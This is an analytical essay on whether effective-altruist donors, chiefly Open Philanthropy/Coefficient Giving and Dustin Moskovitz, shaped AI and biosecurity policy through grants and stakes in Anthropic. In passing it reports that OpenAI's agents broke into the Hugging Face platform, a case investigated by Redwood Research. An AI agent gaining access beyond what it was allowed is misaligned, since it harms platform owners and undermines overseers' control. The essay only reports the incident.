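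Competition and peer review would have answered most of the members' objections, whoever funded RAND. They would do less about the choice of research topics, because reviewers judge whether a study supports its conclusions and seldom ask why the author studied biological weapons instead of biased hiring software. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the AI non-profit Humane Intelligence, came closer to this problem when she warned that people can capture the meaning of "AI governance" by deciding what is most important to measure.

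RAND has published at least one finding that did not support fears of AI-assisted bioweapons. In January 2024 it released an experiment in which teams planned a mock biological attack, some with a chatbot's help and some with only the internet. The chatbot made no measurable difference to how workable the plans were. This is good evidence that RAND's researchers control their findings, though donors may still influence which topics they study, including AI and bioweapons.

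### Senator Cruz's letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny a letter asking him to explain RAND's role in the order in detail by 27 September (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also asked for the names of everyone who had worked on it, everyone RAND had since hired from the federal government, and everyone at RAND who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021.

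These were reasonable requests, and the last would have revealed any RAND fellows paid by an outside donor. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 Senate testimony. That supports the reports that RAND had a large part in the order, though officials who already agreed with Alstott could have written much the same provisions.

In his letter, Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI, but neither company controlled Open Philanthropy.

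Cruz also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". In his next sentence, he narrowed this to companies working on a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for very powerful general-purpose systems that could pose serious security risks. He called the harms Biden wanted to prevent "undefined", but the White House named several in the order, including discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

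His largest claim was that RAND had helped the administration censor Americans and that the AI order would continue the work. He cited RAND's federal contracts to study misinformation and its papers on false information and content moderation. Studying how falsehoods spread is not censorship, and none of these contracts or papers came from Open Philanthropy. He weakened a fair question about who had paid for advice on the order by mixing them with Open Philanthropy's gifts.

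Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Trump also told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

The Trump administration has since become more cautious. By August 2026 it had issued its own order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators complain that its standards are unclear. Through its access to one White House, RAND therefore gained a policy that the next president could revoke at once. The Trump administration, which has no liking for effective altruists, later adopted a milder version of that policy.

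### CSET and grantees with more donors

Open Philanthropy had a much larger role at CSET than at RAND. It gave CSET $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, for the total of $97 million that the Washington Examiner reports.

CSET did not exist before the first grant, so its work before and after the funding cannot be compared. The funder chose a founding director and a field, technology and national security, and the director hired the staff. CSET's spokesperson, Tessa Baker, told Politico that it keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its projects as well as its recommendations. She thus claimed control over topics, which Hiday had not done for RAND. She added that some CSET researchers stress the harms AI does now, which is at least some evidence that the donor does not choose every subject.

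Losing Open Philanthropy's funding would have hurt CSET far more than RAND. Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND totaled $30 million, probably less than a tenth of RAND's income that year, and RAND could carry on without them. CSET in 2021 would have had to replace nearly its whole budget. A director in that position has a strong reason to keep the donor content, even if the donor never asks for anything.

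The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which receives money from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity, is better placed than CSET was to stay independent of its donors. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, paid for its launch in 2001, and it has since raised money from many foundations and several governments. It could lose any one of them and still work on nuclear weapons. Its biosecurity staff would have more to fear from losing Open Philanthropy's funding, because their field has few other donors.

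A think tank's mix of donors can hide an individual researcher's dependence on one of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defended its Open Philanthropy grants by saying that it accepts money from "a broad range of sources" and takes no institutional positions. But one of those grants, in 2020, was specifically for Paul Scharre, a researcher there who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Money from other donors makes the centre less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but it protects Scharre only if the centre would use it to keep him on.

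### Pressure over topics at Johns Hopkins

The most specific accusation of donor influence comes from biosecurity. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a major recipient of Open Philanthropy funding. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, she said her superiors there had urged staff again and again to work on "global catastrophic biological risks" at the expense of other subjects. She said the stated purpose was to win future grants from Open Philanthropy.

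If she is right, the donor's money changed what the centre studied, perhaps without the donor asking for it. The centre's spokesperson replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, which would suggest that the donor chose to fund work already under way. The spokesperson also said that the centre does not direct its work towards existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to do so.

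The second point doesn't address Connell's criticism, which was about catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones. The first point is stronger, but a centre that has studied severe epidemics for years can still spend more time on them once a donor rewards that work.

Connell is a single source, and she is hostile to effective altruism, which she calls a "cult". The emphasis she described on how issues "could be characterized as catastrophic" might mean only that staff relabelled their usual work in grant proposals, as academics often do. Counting the centre's publications by subject before and after 2016, and the proposals it dropped, would show whether the work itself changed.

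### Cremer and Kemp's account

Researchers who criticise their own field's funders have the most direct experience of the third kind of independence. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published such a critique, "Democratizing Risk", in December 2021. Cremer's post about writing the paper, *Democratising Risk* (2021), called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical.

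Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish their paper, and whether funders would then turn against them and their institutions. Some reviewers insisted that the field was diverse and welcomed criticism but, according to her, then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising central figures could cost them money from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others, also privately, thanked them for saying what they would not dare to write themselves.

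She wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted", but thought that a field where people have such fears is neither free nor fair. She wanted effective altruists to break up the big funding bodies, rely less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical work.

Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry that people had discouraged the critics and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against them or their institutions in any decision he made. A third wrote that whoever had predicted anger from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy" and that he was glad the paper was out. The head of EA Funds also offered money for critiques.

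These promises make deliberate retaliation less likely, but a researcher who loses a grant two years later will rarely learn why, so neither she nor her colleagues can tell whether the funder kept its promise. If Cremer's account is right, the pressure also came from senior scholars guessing what funders wanted, which funders can't easily prevent.

Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reception. One called it poorly argued and too broad, and said nobody could tell from Cremer's post whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The reader also said funders could reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. Others objected that funders would then be judging which criticisms of themselves were bad.

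The most useful exchange was about how much agreement a donor may demand. One reader suggested that an animal-rights foundation could prefer applicants who care about animals. Another agreed, but suspected that repeated judgements by the funder's staff would shift the test from caring about animals to sharing the funder's view of how to help them. The same shift could happen in biosecurity. A donor may reasonably fund only people who take extreme pandemics seriously, but researchers lose much more independence if they must also agree that engineered viruses deserve more attention than natural ones.

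### Researchers who would not give their names

Politico found the same fear in Washington. More than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers spoke to its reporter for *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, several of them only anonymously. One wanted to avoid "blowback" from funders linked to effective altruism, and another to avoid losing funding. Two biosecurity researchers whose organisations received money from such groups feared retaliation from them. Both had seen little or no evidence that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks.

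Those two are stronger evidence than an outside critic would be, because their organisations took the money and they disagreed with the donors on a central question but would not say so publicly. Their silence shows donor influence, whether or not any funder has ever punished anyone.

The interviews cannot show how common this is, because the reporter was looking for sceptics and nobody can check an unnamed researcher's story with the funder. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that it was a mistake to treat his group's interest in catastrophic risks as "a dismissal of all other research". He recalled that people had called its pandemic work speculative before COVID, and said the group had no wish to "paper over" real disagreement among experts. His reply defends the funder's choice of topics, but it does not reassure the two researchers at a grantee who feared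 for their jobs.

### Muehlhauser's explanation

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking and recommended several of the RAND gifts, gave a fuller defence in late 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it saw, often because another donor suited them better or because it had other priorities that quarter. He added that most of the guesses he had heard about why it had refused someone were wrong.

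He considered disagreement with grantees normal. By his account, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disputed basic premises of its work, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Its AI staff spent almost no time arguing for particular policies themselves. They funded many groups that often disagreed with one another, some of which campaigned for nearly opposite measures. This is good evidence against the claim that the funder dictates conclusions. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the funder influences which topics get attention, since people who campaign for opposite AI laws all keep officials' attention on AI.

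Muehlhauser also wanted more criticism of AI companies, and a colleague collected examples from staff and grantees. Two of the people on the list were journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the mistake. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is a better example. TNW reported in September 2026 that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was free to investigate OpenAI even though its funder had once supported the company. But this doesn't show that grantees are free to criticize the donor itself. One participant in the discussion guessed that publicly attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well hurt a group's chances of a grant, though he offered no example.

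The sharpest dispute was about right-of-centre groups. Muehlhauser had written that work with conservative audiences was especially urgent and that his team regularly recommended such projects to "several funders". When a reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures, Muehlhauser confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said this exclusion had fuzzy boundaries and was much narrower than critics claimed, and that Good Ventures did fund work engaging with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship.

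Muehlhauser denied that this left conservatives short of money. He said that other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects that looked good enough. His main critic replied that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences discouraged people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team. The critic offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90%, but conceded that it might be much lower in AI governance.

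Both could be partly right. If founders expect the largest donor to refuse them, few will apply, and the funder's staff will see a shortage of good proposals. The donor's preferences would then affect which groups are founded at all. Good Ventures partly changed its mind in October 2025, and a rise in strong conservative applications after that date would suggest that its earlier reluctance had discouraged applicants.

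### Research on funding and conclusions

The best statistics on how sponsors affect findings come from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reached conclusions favouring the company's product about a third more often than other studies did. Standard checks on the quality of the studies' methods did not explain the gap. One likely reason is that a company can choose a convenient question, for instance by testing its drug against a weak alternative.

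That mechanism applies to policy research better than the number does. A foundation, like a drug company, can fund the questions most likely to show that its chosen risk is serious. But it has no drug to sell, and a report on extreme pandemics has no agreed measure of success for counting favourable results.

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied the funding of leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed people who had worked on nuclear weapons policy there. The interviewees described self-censorship and some direct censorship, and said that critics of nuclear weapons policy struggled to get money or jobs. Connell, Cremer and Politico's unnamed researchers made similar complaints.

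The donors in that study included arms companies and governments with nuclear weapons, which had more to lose from an unwelcome report than Good Ventures does. The study is therefore better evidence of how donors can affect a think tank than of how often longtermist donors do. Researchers could find out how often by interviewing current and former staff of catastrophic-risk grantees, which would cost far less than the smallest gift to RAND. They could promise anonymity and choose interviewees at random from staff lists instead of starting with known critics.

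## Donors' financial interests in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz has paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. In 2021 he invested in Anthropic, one of the companies that AI rules would govern. Some critics of ties like this think the donors promote safety rules because the rules would protect their companies from competitors, while others think the donors are too friendly with the companies to restrain them.

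A conflict of interest is a situation that could bias someone's judgement, even if it doesn't. A judge whose brother is on trial has one even if she would give a stranger the same verdict, which is why she steps aside before anyone knows how she would rule. Moskovitz could therefore have had a conflict even if he meant well, and showing that he had one would not establish that it changed any grant.

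Money, personal ties and shared belief can each lead a donor to favour a company. An investor can sell his shares, and a grantmaker can leave decisions about her husband's employer to a colleague. There is no similar remedy for shared belief, and ethics rules rarely treat it as a conflict of interest. A funder and a company that both fear advanced AI will often want the same law even if neither has a financial stake in the other, so their agreement could stem from shared belief rather than money.

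### The ties and which of them remain

| Tie | Kind | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, with a board seat | Institutional, no shares | 2017–2021 | Ended |
| Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic | Money | From 2021 | In an unnamed non-profit since early 2025 |
| FTX's stake in Anthropic | Money | 2022–2024 | Ended |
| Holden Karnofsky's marriage into the Amodei family | Family and money | Engaged by March 2017 | Continues, but he has left the funder for Anthropic |
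| Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | Institutional | Until 2024 | Ended |
| Jason Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust | Institutional | September–December 2023 | Ended |

The OpenAI grant paid $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy received no equity.

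On the same page, Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few foundations are so candid. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable organisations largely on the basis of its technical advisers' views. But it did not say which advisers it had relied on, so they may have included Amodei and Christiano.

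In 2016 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. This separate business tie might have made Moskovitz well disposed towards Altman, but it gave Moskovitz no share in OpenAI's profits.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021 and was for a time a non-voting observer on its board. FTX later invested $500 million, about four times the size of that round. FTX therefore had far more money in Anthropic than Moskovitz did while the FTX Future Fund was giving grants for AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the people winding up FTX sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers, and that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky.

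Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors in October 2023, while he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But even a director with no financial interest has a legal duty of loyalty to the company, and Muehlhauser was recommending grants to think tanks that advised on how to regulate it.

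Matheny, RAND's president, became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which controls the company's board (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". He served on the trust for three months, including October 2023, when President Biden signed the AI order that RAND had helped to draft. Matheny stood to gain nothing from Anthropic's share price, but he was advising the government on rules for a company whose directors he would help choose.

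The formal overlaps of 2023 have mostly ended, though people still move between the organisations. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. His colleague Jacob Trefethen left to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on using AI to prevent and treat disease. Such moves are common in a small field, but they mean that a grantmaker who assesses a critic of Anthropic may be assessing a critic of former colleagues or of a future employer.

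### The transfer of Moskovitz's stake

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. Levine declined to name the non-profit, according to a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The Washington Examiner put the stake at roughly $500 million and described the recipient as Moskovitz's charity.

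Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, argues that the transfer made matters worse. In a social media post, Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures held the shares, that their value had grown to more than $7.7 billion, and that groups dependent on Good Ventures therefore cannot assess Anthropic independently. Moskovitz's spokesperson has not confirmed who holds the shares or what they are worth. If the holder is a private foundation, its public tax return should list them.

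Bass's reasoning has some merit even if his numbers are wrong. When shares rise, a donor who has given them away doesn't get richer, but the charity that holds them has more to spend. Someone who thinks each extra million dollars reduces the risk of catastrophe may care about the charity's budget as much as another investor cares about personal wealth. Even at its 2025 value of $500 million, the Anthropic stake would have been under 3% of the nearly $19 billion Moskovitz was worth in 2023, but by the company's stock market listing in November 2026 it was worth billions.

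But Bass goes much too far when he says that evaluators are on "Anthropic's payroll". His main example is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR told the news site Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. His claim depends on a less direct chain of events, in which an unfavourable report lowers Anthropic's share price, the foundation has less to give, and METR or its funders lose income. An evaluator would have little reason to expect its own report to noticeably shrink its budget.

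The non-profit could end this financial interest by selling the shares, once any restrictions on early investors expire, and buying a broad mix of other assets, though it might miss further gains. Until then, it could at least disclose its identity.

### Whether licensing would serve the donors' companies

In 2023 several of Open Philanthropy's grantees urged Congress to require a government licence for developing the most advanced AI. Critics made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

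1. The donors have stakes in leading AI companies.
2. Licensing would favour those companies over smaller rivals.
3. The donors' grantees urged Congress to adopt licensing.
4. The grantees' advocacy therefore serves the donors' stakes.

Moskovitz had a financial stake in Anthropic when the licensing debate began, as critics claimed. He had none in OpenAI, although critics often list the two companies together. His philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant but owned no part of it.

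The claim about advocacy is also largely true. Alstott and Scharre recommended licensing, and so did Matheny, to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Other grantees disagreed with them.

The hardest question is whether licensing favours large companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench "existing monopolies". Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs only on companies that "already have vast resources", such as OpenAI and Anthropic, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

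The burden on smaller companies depends largely on who needs a licence. If a licence costs $20 million in tests and paperwork, a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI would pay 1% of that budget, while a rival with $50 million would pay 40%, which supports Raji. If the law covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the rival pays nothing, which supports Levine. But the rival would have to pay once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, so Raji is probably right about companies that hope to catch up, while Levine is probably right about those that stay small.

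A company can also lose from a rule that hurts its rivals more. If licensing raised its market share from 20% to 30% but slowed progress so much that the market was half as large, its sales would fall by a quarter. The critics' conclusion holds only if the gain in market share outweighs the slowdown, and many safety advocates want licensing because it would slow development.

The companies' positions fit the critics' theory badly. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which Moskovitz had no equity, had urged Congress to adopt it. Clark's tweet is only one statement, and a company can benefit from a rule it opposes. But anyone who thinks the grantees were acting on Anthropic's behalf has to explain why they recommended a policy that one of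 its founders publicly rejected.

Anthropic seeks laws on its own terms. Its draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single set of national rules is convenient for a company that sells nationwide. Mowshowitz worries a good deal about AI risk himself, so his criticism is slight evidence that people who share Anthropic's fears do not automatically endorse its bills.

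Critics often add that the donors paid for the advocacy because of their investments, but Open Philanthropy was already prioritizing AI risk in 2017, four years before Anthropic's first funding round. Moskovitz told Politico that he invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to non-profits, to address the safety and security of powerful AI, and he pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. His concern about AI probably explains both the grants and the investment.

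That defence works against the accusation of greed, but less well against the worry that an investment can change how its owner sees the company. Someone who invested in Anthropic to make AI safer has a personal reason, apart from profit, to keep believing that the company is doing so.

### Whether the movement is too close to restrain the companies

Williams (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Williams argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry to restrain it and too willing to let AI inherit the world, and wants humanists to lead instead.

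This charge is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the licensing argument. If strict rules help the companies, the companies' allies should want strict rules, and Williams would have less to complain about. The two charges are compatible only if donors favour moderate rules, strict enough to burden challengers but mild enough to let the leading companies carry on. The best test is therefore how donors respond to proposals that would cost Anthropic a great deal, such as a halt to the development of more powerful models.

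Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reports her accusation in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* and considers PauseAI and similar groups unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic's shares. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer is less likely to be unfairly suspicious of it. But Coefficient may have refused for other reasons, such as its staff thinking that protests don't work or that a pause is a bad idea. In that case, they would have turned Elmore down even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

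The evidence of social closeness is better. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, who had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but many of their staff have not. People generally find it harder to campaign against a company when they know its employees and think they are decent.

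The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, nevertheless led a public statement attacking Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the listing. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Moskovitz also told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". If the non-profit that holds his shares also funds his causes, the slowdown he called for could reduce the non-profit's income.

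These examples count against Williams's claim as a description of everyone in the movement, but they are weaker evidence about the movement's funding. A donor risks very little by making a statement, and the Center for AI Safety received its grant years before its campaign. A large new Coefficient grant to a group that wants to halt Anthropic's work would be stronger evidence.

### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

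The conflict could soon become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Transformer had put it at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. A law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would now reduce the founders' promised gifts by about $11 billion, more than Coefficient has directed in its whole history.

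Anthropic's founders include its chief executive, president and chief science officer. A safety group could therefore depend on donations from people who run the company it is supposed to monitor.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees are a more dispersed source of donations. Many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. When they give shares, the company matches the gift with more of its own stock, so a charity that waits to sell would itself become a shareholder. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds, so a charity that refuses gifts from employees of AI companies could accept one by mistake unless it asks who the donor is.

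Anthropic has recognised part of the problem. Its safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies hire outside bodies to review their safety claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. METR's rules would exclude some of that money. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety and two other research groups had published no policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

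These groups would depend on AI share prices even if their donors never interfered. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI companies just when the case for auditing them had grown stronger. This might happen after a serious accident, for instance. A group could protect itself by selling donated shares at once and keeping a few years' running costs in reserve.

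Smith interviewed Alexander Berger in September, described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and asked about the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger replied. He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it tried to share notes with everyone. He also pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation funds several of the same subjects as Coefficient.

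Berger is right that Anthropic neither owns nor runs Coefficient, and that most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Facebook. But his reply covered only the past and present, and most of the money from Anthropic's staff has not arrived. He could make his reply more convincing by publishing how much of Coefficient's money comes from Anthropic shareholders each year, and who decides on grants to Anthropic's critics. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described its relationships with OpenAI in a separate section of the grant page, but most new grants no longer have a page where such a section could appear.

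### Pandemic and nuclear advocacy

The charge is weak outside AI. Nothing suggests that Moskovitz, Tuna or Jaan Tallinn has a stake in vaccine makers or weapons companies comparable to the Anthropic shares. When their grantees ask a government to stockpile masks or keep talking to Russia about warheads, the donors do not profit if it agrees. In nuclear policy, the financial interests are mostly on the other side, since arms manufacturers also fund think tanks.

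Donors with shares in AI companies have the same conflict of interest over one kind of biosecurity grant as they have over grants for AI policy. Some biosecurity specialists argue that AI could help people make biological weapons, and that governments should therefore regulate AI models. Alstott stressed this danger when he testified to the Senate in September 2023. A biosecurity grant that pays for such work can affect AI companies as directly as a grant for AI policy.

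SecureBio, an American non-profit, looks for new pathogens in sewage and tests how much AI models know about virology. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work, was among the first to discuss publicly how gifts from Anthropic's staff might change what charities receive. A large gift from them would create a conflict of interest if it paid for tests of Claude, because SecureBio would be judging its donors' product, but not if it paid for sewage monitoring, because no result could help or harm Anthropic.

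## Whether donor money changed which risks governments put first

Donors' conflicts of interest matter to the public mainly if their money changed what governments did. Critics tend to assume that it did, and grantees often claim so when they report to funders, since a record of influence helps them raise more money. Both sides therefore have a reason to overstate the effect.

### The causal claim

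The full claim has three steps:

1. Donors' money increased the number of people urging governments to act on a risk.
2. Those people got officials to give the risk a higher priority.
3. Other risks lost attention as a result.

The claim that donor money changed which risks governments put first can fail at any step. Ministers might ignore the experts a donor pays for. Or they might listen and set up a new unit, but fund it with new money and take nothing away from flood defence.

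To show that donor money brought more people into the debate, we need a comparison with groups that got no grant, because some grant recipients would have worked unpaid or found another funder. To show that these people raised a risk's priority, we need cases where officials adopted a specific proposal after hearing it from them and had not already drafted it. To show that other issues lost attention, we need to name those issues and show that their money, staff or legislative time fell below what officials had planned.

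Three events make it harder to isolate the effect of donor money: the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November. Longtermist giving grew over roughly the same years, so money and official interest would have risen together even if the grants had achieved nothing. The most informative cases are those where officials acted before the event, or where money and events pushed government priorities in opposite directions.

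### A British parliamentary group

The APPG for Future Generations is a good first test because it was small and its staff kept unusually frank records. Two Cambridge students founded it in 2017 without a grant. In March 2019 Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, began running it with £28,000 raised through the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021) is a collection of essays from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. Hilton wrote in it that "you can't just buy political change, at least not in the UK", but he thought a small grant to the right person could help start it.

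The group had 23 members when he started, and few parliamentarians came to its events. It had 75 members about a year later and 108 by June 2021. This supports the first step of the claim, though the general election of December 2019 also helped by bringing in new MPs for the grant-funded recruiter to recruit. The number of MPs in the group rose from 16 to 35 in the two months after the election.

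*APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021*, by Hilton and his colleague Natasha Brian (2021), covers the thirteen months to June 2021, when £63,500 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. They claimed two policy changes, a British government promise to review how it assesses risks and a Scottish government plan to appoint a Future Generations Commissioner. The year before, the group had claimed credit for a House of Lords committee on risk planning. Brian and Hilton put the cost of a major policy success at about £35,000.

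They gave each change two percentages. "Attribution" is the group's share of the work that outside organisations did to bring about the change. The "counterfactual" is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. These can differ widely. If ten groups each do an indispensable tenth of the work, each has an attribution of 10% and a counterfactual of 100%.

For the review of risk assessment, Brian and Hilton estimated an attribution of 85% and a counterfactual of 67%. They had some good evidence of their influence, better than most advocacy groups can produce. In November 2020, after the secretariat wrote a paper on the subject, Cabinet Office staff privately emailed a promise to hold a review. The government made the promise public in March 2021, and the deputy national security adviser thanked Hilton for his contribution.

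COVID-19 had just exposed the weaknesses of British risk planning, so officials already had good reason to review it. Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening without their advocacy at under 10%. They succeeded so easily that they suspected officials had already planned one, and they raised the figure to a third. They also advised other advocates to push on "doors that will open if pushed". This is sensible advice, but a group that follows it will have successes that required little advocacy.

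The same difficulty applies to the Lords committee, which the Lords confirmed in April 2020, weeks after the pandemic reached Britain. Hilton himself expected COVID-19 to make the government receptive to the committee's recommendations.

In December 2025 Hilton reassessed these claims under his forum name, weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He cut the attribution for the committee and the review to 50%, because other groups had done much of the work of getting recommendations adopted, and lowered their impact rating from high to medium. For the Scottish plan he cut attribution from 95% to 45% and impact from medium to low, since Scotland still had no commissioner and seemed unlikely to get one. He left both counterfactuals unchanged.

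His account of what officials changed is more useful than the percentages. They had begun to assess some risks over five years instead of two and relied less on a misleading "reasonable worst-case" scenario. They had not publicly changed the spending rules to favour long-term resilience, and the public version of the national risk register still left out supervolcanoes and AI. So the group probably helped to improve a general method of assessing risk, which is as useful for floods as for engineered viruses, and there is no sign that any other risk was given lower priority as a result.

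The funders also had less control over the group's subjects than critics might expect. When Hilton's colleague Caroline Baylon took over in 2022, the group moved from pandemics and risk management towards Ukraine and her specialities, defence and scenario planning. Hilton wrote that effective altruist funders may for a while have paid for work that did not closely match their interests. In early 2024 Baylon had a family emergency, nobody could replace her, and the group lost its registration until late 2025.

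In reply to the 2021 report, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credited a wider network of British groups, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and university researchers, with much of the government's interest in extreme risks. There is some support for this. When the Cabinet Office minister Penny Mordaunt launched a consultation on national resilience in 2021, she mentioned the work of the Cambridge centre and of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both of which had longtermist funding. But a claim about a network is much harder to check than one about a single paper, because no one can say what the government would have heard without the network.

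### Pandemic and nuclear budgets

Guarding Against Pandemics, the group that Sam Bankman-Fried financed, tested in nearly ideal conditions whether donor money could change government priorities. It lobbied Congress for prevention money while COVID-19 was killing large numbers of Americans. President Biden had proposed $30 billion for much the same purpose in March 2021. Advocates expected the pandemic to help them. In *The Long View*, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that the pandemic should prompt large investments against both natural and engineered pathogens.

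Congress shrank the proposed $30 billion in negotiations and then left it out of the main spending law it passed in August 2022. That December it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which cost far less. Donor money had certainly paid for more advocates and perhaps drawn some attention to the issue. But Congress did not provide the $30 billion even during a pandemic, with support from a rich donor and a sympathetic president, so it is hard to believe that grants alone often determine public spending.

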